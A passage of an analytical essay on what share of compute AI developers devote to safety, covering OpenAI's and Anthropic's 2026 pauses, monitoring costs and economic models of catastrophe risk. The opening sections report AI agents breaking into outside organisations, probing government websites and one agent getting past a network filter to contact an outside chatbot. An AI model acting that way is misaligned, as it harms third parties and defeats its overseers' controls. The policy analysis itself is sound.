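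OpenAI stopped internal use of the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model further and built a new monitoring system. It then restored limited access. During the pause, its researchers could not use a very capable tool. The first version of the new safeguards was deliberately strict, so it also interrupted harmless work.

The new monitor will probably need more compute than the old controls because it follows the whole course of a task, while they judged each action separately. If an agent takes 100 steps of equal length, a monitor that reads each step once reads 100 steps of text, but one that starts again from the beginning after every step reads 5,050. Developers can reduce the compute needed by storing earlier results or checking less often. Still, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used by the monitored agents. If those agents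 used a fifth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add another 4 percent of the company's total, about the same share as all of Anthropic's measured safety work.

Some evidence suggests that the money is well spent. OpenAI recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place, and they caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low in severity. But the sample was small, and OpenAI graded the results itself. It had also designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so new kinds of failure would be a harder test.

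The next pauses affected training. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering this. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the details. The company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task.)

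In September OpenAI went further and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI did this because an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

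Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks.

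The developers gave something up by pausing, and they deserve some credit for that. But the pauses are weak evidence of a habit of setting resources aside, because each came after a model had already done something it shouldn't have. A developer with fewer incidents would have paused less, and so would one that failed to notice its incidents. Days of pause are therefore a poor measure of a developer's commitment to safety.

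Pausing a model's training doesn't reliably raise the share of a developer's resources that goes to safety. The developer can use the freed chips to run other capability experiments or serve customers. The pause adds to safety research only if the developer assigns the freed chips and staff to safety work.

### Delays and staff moves planned in advance

Late in 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies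 are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic decided on the delay after a summer of incidents across the industry, and might not have done so without them. But it made the decision before the training run began and for reasons that concern the next model, so the delay is much closer to a set-aside than the August pauses were. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's share prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and commits it to slowing down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic went somewhat further than that commitment by postponing a model on its own.

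Anthropic has also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now transferring more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The first group came mainly from the pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams, so the transfers took people from both capability research and serving customers. Together the two groups are more than four times as large as OpenAI's Superalignment team was when OpenAI disbanded it.

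Part of the safety effort goes into ordinary computer security rather than research on making models less harmful or easier to check. Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, is replacing outside software with its own, and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. This work makes models harder to steal but does little to show whether they can be trusted.

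The delay reserves time and the transfers reserve people, but neither guarantees any compute. The chips that would have trained the new model in November can run smaller capability experiments until January, and the transferred researchers could run short of compute, as the Superalignment team did. Repeating July's measurement during the delay would show whether compute had been reassigned along with the staff.

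According to *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, from the Russian technology site The Geek, Anthropic is also experimenting with not using each new frontier model for research aimed at building stronger ones during the first 14 days after training. Safety researchers may use the model during that time. This reserves a capability gain for safety, but for much less time than the roughly nine months AI Futures Project suggested.

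AI agents can do a lot of work in two weeks because they can run around the clock. The nine copies of Claude in the April demonstration worked for 800 hours in total, or less than four days each if they ran side by side. Anthropic could fit three such rounds in a row into 14 days, and run many teams at once. In practice it would have less time, because it has to check the new model first.

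## How large the share should be: economic models

None of the promised shares, from 20 percent to one third, came from a calculation of how much risk it would remove. Economists have a general condition for such calculations: spend on safety until the last unit removes no more expected loss than it costs. (Expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause.)

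Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If another $1 billion of safety spending lowers its probability by 0.02 percentage points, that money removes $2 billion of expected loss and is worth spending. If the next $1 billion lowers the probability by only 0.005 percentage points, it removes $500 million of expected loss and isn't worth spending. The best budget lies between the two.

Applying the condition requires knowing the size of the risk, how far extra spending lowers it, and the value of what the spending protects. A large risk alone doesn't justify a large budget, because spending that can't lower the risk is wasted. The condition concerns the effect of the next unit of spending, not the average effect. A developer's first safety team may remove a great deal of risk even if a tenth team would remove almost none.

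### Jones's estimate for a whole economy

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the condition to national income. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines one person who stands for everyone and divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x* for about ten years. At the end of that time there is a single risk, δ(*x*), that AI kills everyone. The rest of life is worth *V* to those who survive, and a discount factor β reduces this value because it lies in the future. The person chooses *x* to make the following as large as possible:

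u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

The best choice satisfies u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V. The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk from spending that dollar on safety, multiplied by the value of the future it protects. Jones rearranges this to find *s*, the share of income that should go to safety:

s / (1 − s) = elasticity of risk × size of risk × value of life

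The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what the average American consumed in 2023. Jones assumes a risk of 1 percent and suggests that the elasticity is at least 0.01. Multiplying the value of life, the risk and the elasticity gives at least 0.018, so it could be worth spending at least 1.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on safety.

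His full model gives a much larger share. It assumes that spending could remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The elasticity at that level of spending is 0.275, more than 27 times the cautious figure in the rough calculation. The higher elasticity accounts for the whole increase, because the other two factors are smaller than in the rough calculation.

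Jones also varies his assumptions one at a time. The recommended share falls to 5.9 percent of GDP if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Halving the initial risk gives 8.3 percent, and doubling it gives 23.2 percent. The highest figure, 29.5 percent, comes from including the welfare of one future generation the same size as the present population. Jones gives future generations no weight in the other results, so the case for substantial spending doesn't depend on concern for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about government spending on catastrophes in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, using standard cost-benefit analysis.

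A risk of 1 percent is low compared with many AI researchers' estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. These estimates are opinions, formed without any record of past AI catastrophes. Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. This shows that a society will bear costs on this scale, but Jones acknowledges there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount.

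To allow for uncertainty, he ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and several other quantities. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. In most of those, the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

### The effect that nobody has measured

Nobody has measured how much safety spending lowers the risk of a catastrophe, which is the largest gap in this calculation. Jones had to assume a value, and the table shows how his answer changes with that value when his other baseline assumptions stay the same. The middle three rows are his own results, and the first and last come from solving his equation with other values.

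| Removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate | Best safety spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.00% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| 99% | 6.9% | 0.52% |

The best share of GDP to spend on safety research is zero if spending a full year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 percent of the removable risk. Above that threshold the share rises steeply, reaching 7.2 percent of GDP at 20 percent effectiveness. At high levels of effectiveness it falls again, because less money is enough to remove most of the risk. Analysts cannot determine from existing evidence whether the actual effectiveness is above or below the 15 percent threshold.

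Researchers can measure intermediate results. OpenAI, for instance, counted how many misaligned actions its new safeguards caught when it recreated earlier failures. To turn that count into a change in the probability of catastrophe, someone would have to judge how often such actions would lead to catastrophe. Gan's compute model also depends on a judgment, about how productive safety research is. If it is a quarter as productive as he assumes, the probability of catastrophe at full speed rises from 75 to 98 percent. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

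It is easier to calculate how much spending would have to reduce the risk of death to be worthwhile. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Anthropic's safety compute costs roughly $1.6 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. That spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability that all of them would die by about one in two million. Another $1.6 billion would have to lower the probability by the same amount again.

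Many people who take the risk seriously would accept that safety research can meet such a low standard. This supports spending a good deal more than developers do now, but it doesn't show how large the share should be.

### From national income to one company's compute

Jones's percentages are shares of GDP, so they can't be applied directly to a developer's compute. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, around seven times Anthropic's annual spending on compute at its third-quarter rate. Spending on a national scale would have to include much besides compute, such as defences against engineered viruses, which Jones mentions as one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

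A company also gives up different things for safety than the people in Jones's model do. Those people give up ordinary consumption, which is itself harmless, and their income doesn't depend on how much they spend on safety. A developer that takes the chips from capability research delays its later models. That delay is a loss, but it can also reduce risk by leaving more time for safety work. A calculation for a company would have to include both effects.

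Compute is only one input to safety research. If a developer doubles its safety team's chips without hiring anyone, the team may run out of ideas or time before it runs out of compute. An estimate of the effect of funding, which can pay for people as well as chips, would then overstate the effect of compute alone.

Finally, the right amount of safety work depends on the danger, while a percentage depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models and each needs 10 units of compute for safety research. If the first has 100 units in total and the second has 200 because it serves more customers, their safety shares should be 10 and 5 percent. (Monitoring is an exception, because the compute it needs grows with use.)

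For these reasons, Jones's 15.8 percent is not evidence for OpenAI's promise of 20 percent or against the one third proposed by Bengio and colleagues. His work is more relevant to how much society as a whole should contribute. He ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, to fund safety research.

### Why safety's share rises with wealth

The 2025 model covers one decision, but Jones's earlier paper, *Life and Growth* (2016), studies how the balance between safety and consumption changes as a society grows richer. In its model, an economy can direct research towards ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. Jones finds that the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so society increasingly prefers safety. The best growth rate can then be much lower than the maximum, and in some cases it is zero.

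The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an additional dollar to a quarter. Giving up a dollar for safety therefore hurts a rich person much less than a poor one. The rich person's life, which the dollar helps protect, is also more enjoyable.

With the form of utility that Jones and later authors use, the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, is:

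a × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

Here *a* is a constant that sets how much better life is than death. Suppose γ is 2 and a year of life is currently worth 4 years of consumption. If consumption doubles, a year of life becomes worth 9 years of consumption at the new level, so its dollar value is 4.5 times as high. If γ is 0.5, the value of a year of life settles near 2 years of consumption as people get richer, so getting richer still gives them no reason to keep raising the share devoted to safety.

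An earlier draft of the same paper compares the choice to Russian roulette: each new technology raises consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone. Jones asks when a society becomes rich enough to stop playing. Under many common assumptions about preferences, including γ equal to 1, society eventually chooses safety over higher consumption.

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this reasoning to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft of a working paper from 2020, divides workers and scientists between a consumption sector and a safety sector. The hazard, which he treats as a continuous rate, rises with total consumption *C* and falls with total safety output *H*:

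hazard = constant × C^ε / H^β

If a society keeps a promise to give safety a fixed share of its workers and scientists, consumption and safety output eventually grow at the same rate. Under this formula, the hazard then falls if β is larger than ε, but rises without limit if ε is larger. For example, if ε is 1.5 and β is 1, the hazard rises by 41 percent when both sectors double in size. To keep it constant, safety output would have to grow to 2.8 times its size while consumption doubled.

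In Aschenbrenner's model, people can change the shares as they grow richer. When γ is high enough, they move labour and scientists into safety even if they care little about the distant future. The hazard can then rise while society is too poor to spend much on safety and fall later. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find a similar threshold. When γ is above 1, a planner who weighs harms and benefits for everyone accepts very little existential risk, no matter how much growth AI brings.

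Macroeconomists have reasonable evidence about preferences. Their central estimates of γ are about 1.5, though these come from ordinary decisions about money, not choices about extinction. Nobody has comparable evidence for ε and β. The models therefore give good grounds to expect richer societies to want more safety, but they can't show that the extra spending would reduce the hazard. Aschenbrenner finds that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research becomes much harder over time.

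The argument also does not automatically apply to a company whose revenue is growing. The wealth in these models belongs to the people whose lives are at stake. Anthropic or OpenAI can become much richer while its customers and the public do not, and its managers may want to spend the money on other things.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that faster technological development can reduce the total risk when the danger comes from living with a technology. Suppose a risky stage of development has a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If society spends 50 years at that stage, the total risk is about 5 percent. If it develops twice as fast and leaves after 25 years, the total is about 2.5 percent.

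This works only if a safer stage follows, and growing wealth may lead to one. In their model, the planner at first consumes as much as technology allows, so the hazard rises. Later, if γ is above 1, the planner gives up a growing fraction of possible consumption for safety, and the hazard falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely. Faster growth brings that safer period forward. Expecting a better future also gives people a reason to spend more on safety today.

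In one illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard at about 0.1 percent a year and the probability of long-term survival at about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that probability by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the size of the gain is not a forecast.

The conclusion changes if the danger comes from introducing new technologies. If each invention carries a fixed risk, developing twice as many a year doubles the annual risk but halves the time needed to develop a given number, so the total risk stays the same. If developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them one after another, faster growth can raise the total risk.

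The calculation also assumes that safety keeps pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. In that example, accelerating the dangerous technology enough reduces the probability of long-term survival from a positive number to zero. Taking chips from safety research to build models faster is much closer to this example than to the balanced growth that lowers risk.

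The philosopher David Thorstad argued that Aschenbrenner's original model ties risk to consumption, although technology probably causes the most worrying risks (*Summary: High risk, low reward*). In their joint paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend on technology and the planner's policy, which they believe answers the criticism.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a society could always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all its additional output into safety. If that is false, catastrophe is certain in their model at any speed of growth, unless consumption falls to zero. In a newer version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they write that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. This is an argument against stopping technology altogether, but a developer could still be moving too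 fast.

The effect of wealth is also slow. In their illustration, technology grows by 2 percent a year, or only about 6 percent in three years. Unless AI greatly speeds up growth, people won't become rich enough within one or two generations of AI models to change their minds about safety.

### Why a competing developer chooses a smaller share

The planner in these growth models cares about everyone, while a developer has rivals and keeps much of the reward for winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI and reduces the company's chance of building it first.

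An invented example shows how this affects the safety share. Two identical developers each have a 50 percent chance of winning a $1 trillion prize. The winner's AGI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case nobody gets the prize. One developer considers moving some compute from speed to safety. This would cut its chance of winning to 40 percent and the risk of catastrophe from its own AGI to 6 percent.

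| | Neither moves compute | One moves compute | Both move compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% | 8.4% | 6% |
| Expected prize, developer that moves first | $450 billion | $376 billion | $470 billion |
| Expected prize, its rival | $450 billion | $540 billion | $470 billion |

If only one developer moves compute to oversight, it loses $74 billion in expected prize money and its rival gains $90 billion. A planner doesn't mind which of them wins, and sees a lower risk and a slightly higher total expected prize. Ignoring the cost of delay, both developers would be better off if both moved compute. But either could then raise its expected prize from $470 billion to $540 billion by moving its compute back.

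The developer also bears only a small part of the damage. If it is worth $1 trillion and counts only the loss of that value, an extra $1.6 billion of safety compute is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.16 percentage points, or about one in 600. The threshold based on American lives was one in two million. Managers and employees don't want to die either, so their threshold may be lower than the developer's financial one, but they still have a financial reason to choose less safety than the public would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of this shared danger from the effect of competing for the prize.

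Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts them towards speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, because a company that drops out may still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival. The researchers also find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to commit themselves and a cautious public competitor can help in some circumstances.

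The lack of measurements weakens this argument less than it weakens Jones's percentages. If safety spending lowers risk for everyone but reduces a developer's chance of winning, a competing developer has a reason to spend less than a planner would. How much less depends on how well the spending works. If it had no effect on risk, the developer and the planner would both spend nothing. Competition could also encourage safety work if safer models attracted enough customers.

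The race model also assumes that each company makes one decision and keeps to it, but real developers can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two companies adjust their speed over time. In this model, the companies can race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities, because a rival may pull ahead before anyone outside notices.

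## Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

A developer that wants more compute for safety research has to take it from its customers or from capability research. The race model in the previous section leaves out customers, and the growth models leave out compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes all three uses of compute and asks whether taking it from customers or from capability research removes more hazard for each unit of service customers lose.

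In his model, a regulator divides one developer's compute to minimize the probability of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A service budget limits how much service the regulator can take from customers, and a deadline prevents it from delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a rival could overtake the developer.

### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

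Gan follows the developer through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The developer starts with the earlier split of 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. If it keeps this split, which Gan calls full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months.

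Each month, capability grows by:

φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. *K* is the developer's total compute, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent *ε* sets how strongly progress responds to research compute. It is ½ in the baseline, so doubling the rate of progress takes four times the research compute. *φ(F)* is the productivity of research that uses a model of capability *F*. It rises tenfold over the period because stronger models are better at AI research.

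Suppose the developer halves its research share, from 50 to 25 percent. The square root of one half is 0.707, so at any given date and level of capability, research runs at about 71 percent of full speed. If compute didn't grow, the takeoff period would last 25.5 months instead of 18.

Growing compute shortens the delay. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve, and the research effort that the developer has accumulated by month *t* is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At full speed, this expression reaches 1.83 in month 18. A developer that halves its research share accumulates 0.707 times as much effort in the same time, so the expression must reach 1.83 ÷ 0.707, or 2.59, which happens in month 22.1. Halving the research share therefore delays the end of the takeoff period by 4.1 months.

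Safety knowledge, *S*, grows each month by:

σ × y(s), where y(s) = ½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 0.05)

Here *s* is safety research's share of compute, *σ* is the knowledge that a month of work adds at the starting share of 5 percent, and *y(s)* adjusts *σ* for other shares. The first ½ represents the learning that needs no dedicated compute. If the developer doubles the safety share to 10 percent, *y(s)* becomes ½ + ½ × 1.414, or 1.207, which is the rise of about a fifth mentioned earlier.

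Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of capability progress] × e^(−S)

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) defines state hazard, *h(F)*, as the danger per month of having a model of capability F in use. The longer people use a model, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions. Step hazard, *k(F)*, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how fast. At full speed, each kind makes up half of the total hazard.

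Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard through the factor *e^(−S)*. After 18 months, S is 1.55 if the developer has kept the safety share at 5 percent and 1.87 if it has used 10 percent. For the same model advancing at the same pace, the hazard is about 27 percent lower with the 10 percent share.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. The baseline has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

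### What the service budget buys

Gan values customer services at the square root of the product of model quality and the compute customers get. The square root makes each further chip worth less, because customers use their first chips for what they value most. Model quality rises tenfold over the takeoff period, and he discounts later services by 3 percent a year.

In the main example, the service budget is 11.5 percent of the services that customers would receive at full speed during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If customers bear the whole loss through a constant cut in their share of compute, they keep 88.5 percent of the value of their services. That takes only 78.3 percent (0.885 × 0.885) of their compute, because the value of services grows with the square root of compute. Customers' share falls from 45 percent to about 35.2 percent, and safety research gets the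 difference, which raises its share from 5 to 14.77 percent (calculated from the unrounded budget).

Safety learning then runs about 36 percent faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the developer concentrates the extra safety work early in the period, the probability falls to 51 percent with the same loss to customers.

The size of this budget is chosen by assumption, because the model has no exchange rate between lost services and lower risk. The model can be used to compare ways to free up resources for safety, but not to determine how much a society should give up. Customers in the model lose only by receiving fewer or later services. Since the model has no prices, it can't be used to work out who would bear the cost in money.

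### Why slowing research buys time and costs later services

Suppose the developer has already raised safety research to 14.77 percent of its compute and wants to add one more percentage point. Safety research gets the same amount of extra compute whether it comes from customers or from capability research, so the comparison depends on what else changes.

If customers give up the compute, AI still reaches every level of capability on schedule, but customers lose another 1.26 percent of their services for the takeoff period.

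If capability research gives up the compute, progress slows and the takeoff period ends 0.11 months later, a little over three days. Slower progress lowers the hazard by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each stronger model arrives, but raises it by keeping each model in use longer. In the baseline, the reduction from extra learning is more than five times the increase from longer exposure. A point of compute from capability research therefore removes about 25 percent more hazard than a point from customers.

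In this case, customers keep all their chips but still lose 0.95 percent of their services over the takeoff period, because better models reach them later.

Customers also wait longer for the compute that capability research frees up. In the model, that research is no longer needed once the takeoff period ends, and its half of the chips becomes available. If customers can use all of it, their share rises to 95 percent, and every day of delay postpones that increase. If they can't use any of it, perhaps because the data centres are better suited to training than to serving customers, their share only returns to 45 percent, so the delay postpones a much smaller increase.

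The table combines these effects for one percentage point of compute. It converts Gan's index of service value into percentages of the services customers would receive at full speed during the takeoff period.

| | Customers give up the point | Research gives it up, customers can use all freed compute | Research gives it up, customers can use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in cumulative hazard | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
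| Services lost from fewer chips | 1.26% | 0% | 0% |
| Services lost because better models arrive later | 0% | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| Services lost because freed compute arrives later | 0% | 1.16% | 0.24% |
| Total services lost | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
| Fall in hazard per 1% of services lost | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

If customers can use all the freed compute, they are the cheaper source. If they can use none, capability research is cheaper.

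The two options break even if the end of the takeoff period raises the value of customer services by 34 percent. A point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers, so it is the better choice as long as the resulting loss of services is less than 25 percent larger, which puts the limit at about 1.57 percent of services. Later models account for 0.95 percentage points of that limit, and the delay in freed compute uses up the remaining 0.62 when the value of customer services rises by 34 percent. If value grows with the square root of compute, that rise requires about 80 percent more compute, so the customers' share would have to increase from 35.2 to 63.5 percent.

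Gan's funding threshold is 63.5 percent of all compute. If customers can use more than that after the takeoff period, the compute for extra safety research should come from their share. If they can use less, some should also come from capability research.

At this budget, the decision makes little difference to the risk. Even when customers can't use any freed compute, allowing cuts to capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 51.0 to 50.1 percent, if the developer can vary its compute shares over time. When customers can use all of it, the reduction is close to zero.

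### Probabilities taken from an example

The fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from risks that Gan assumes, and he says his numbers aren't estimates. He took the 75 percent from AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard it would be to align. The 18 months come from the same example.

AI Futures Project also judged that strict risk limits, enforced by outside assessors, could lower the probability to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual 5 percent of compute. He then sets σ, the productivity of safety research, so that the pause lowers the probability from 75 to 40 percent.

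That value, 0.086 a month, is high: one year of safety research at the starting share would cut the hazard of every later model by 64 percent. It may be right, but no measurement supports it. If the pause reduced the probability of catastrophe only to 50 percent, the same service budget would leave it at 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause reduced it to 30 percent, the budget would leave it at 43 percent.

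In a second version, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The service budget lowers it to 14 percent. This is the first result with a different starting risk, not separate support for it, because Gan assumes that a pause cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion in both versions. The set-aside therefore cuts cumulative hazard by about 49 percent in both. With a starting risk of 10 percent, the final risk is 5.3 percent.

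The funding threshold stays at 63.5 percent in all of these versions. Multiplying every hazard by the same number changes how much risk each source of compute removes, but not which source removes more for its cost. So two people who put the risk at 5 and 90 percent could agree on who should give up the compute if they agreed on the rest of the model.

### How one developer's accounts change the answer

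Tom's Hardware calculated that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's baseline, everything except customer inference takes only 55 percent.

When capability research has a larger share of compute, less is lost by taking compute from it instead of from customers. Taking one percentage point from a 73 percent share slows research less than taking one from a 50 percent share. Customers also start with fewer chips, so each point they lose matters more to them. Gan finds that once capability research has more than 64 percent of compute, taking from it loses less than taking from customers, even if customers can use everything that the research frees. He concludes that, based on Anthropic's 2026 accounts, extra compute for safety should come from slowing capability research and not from customers whose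 access is already rationed.

The accounts support this less firmly than the gap between 73 and 64 percent suggests. The 73 percent includes free use of Claude, safety research and the company's own everyday use of its models. Subtracting free use leaves around 66 percent. Subtracting safety research as well leaves about 62 percent, slightly below 64, if safety research's share in the measured week of July was typical. Some of that 62 percent is internal use unrelated to research. Gan recognises that the true research share could be below the point where the answer changes.

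The corresponding minimum for Anthropic in 2025 was 62 percent. The share also changes quickly. OpenAI's fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025. A regulator who chose the source of safety compute based on one year's accounts might have the wrong source the next year.

Anthropic also told investors that customers want more compute than it has available. This is some evidence that customers could use freed chips, which in the baseline would favour taking the compute from them. But Gan also infers that Anthropic presumably values research compute above the revenue it would earn from selling it, since it keeps compute for research that it could sell. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals. A regulator who also counts the risk of catastrophe would value the research less, which is a reason to trim research compute first.

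### A larger service budget

Customers first drop the uses they value least, so each further percentage point of compute they give up is a greater loss to them. The loss from slowing capability research doesn't grow in the same way. The more compute is set aside for oversight, the stronger the case for taking it from capability research.

The table shows three budgets. The customers' share is what they would keep during the takeoff period if they funded all the extra safety research at a constant rate. The last three columns give the probability of catastrophe under the best schedules Gan found, in which the developer can change its shares up to eleven times.

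| Services customers may lose | Customers' share of compute | Funding threshold | Risk if only customers give up compute | Risk if research may too, all freed compute usable | Risk if research may too, none usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 35.2% | 63.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 19.3% | 106.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 4.3% | 436.4% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

If the threshold is above 100 percent, taking compute from capability research loses less than taking it from customers, however much compute customers can use. In practice, a threshold above 95 percent is enough, because safety research keeps its 5 percent after the takeoff period. The threshold reaches 95 percent when the budget is about 30 percent of services.

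The source of the compute matters little when the set-aside is small but a great deal when it is large. If customers alone supplied the largest set-aside, they would give up almost all of their chips, and losing another percentage point of compute would hurt them nearly three times as much as it would with the smallest set-aside. They would still face a 30 percent risk. Sharing the same total loss with capability research lowers that risk to 21 percent or less.

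### Which conclusions survive other assumptions

Gan reruns the comparison, changing many of the assumptions one at a time. The table shows which source of compute is cheaper at the 11.5 percent budget.

| Assumption | Funding threshold | Cheaper source if customers can use all freed compute | Cheaper source if they can use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Customers | Research |
| Takeoff period of 9 or 36 months | 60.6% or 60.9% | Customers | Research |
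| State hazard is a quarter or three quarters of the total | 65.3% or 61.8% | Customers | Research |
| State hazard continues in full after the takeoff period | 65.8% | Customers | Research |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research | Research |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers | Customers |
| Research pace responds weakly to compute (ε = 0.3) | 98.2% | Research | Research |
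| Research pace is proportional to compute (ε = 1) | 41.1% | Customers | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Research | Research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers | Customers |
| Extra services lose value faster (fourth root) | 239.9% | Research | Research |
| Extra services lose value more slowly (power of ¾) | 42.9% | Customers | Customers |

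Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute depends heavily on how compute works as an input to research and on how much customers value additional services. It hardly depends on how dangerous AI is, when the danger comes or how long the takeoff period lasts.

The productivity of safety research is an exception among the assumptions about danger. If safety research achieves very little, slowing capability research mainly leaves each model in use for longer. Below about 16 percent of the baseline productivity, taking a point of compute from capability research reduces the hazard less than taking a point from customers, though both still reduce it. The threshold still rises with the budget. At a tenth of the baseline productivity, it goes from 38 percent with the smallest budget in the table above to 140 percent with the largest.

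The assumed value of additional services may be the weakest part of the baseline, and it is one of the few parts that can be compared with market data. If customers pay what the last unit of service is worth to them, a square root implies that a 1 percent price cut raises use by about 2 percent. Gan cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues that a 1 percent price cut raises use of language models by only a little more than 1 percent in the short run, which implies that value levels off much faster than a square root. Even with the fourth root in the table, which corresponds to a 1.33 percent rise in use, taking the compute from capability research loses less value than taking it from customers in both cases.

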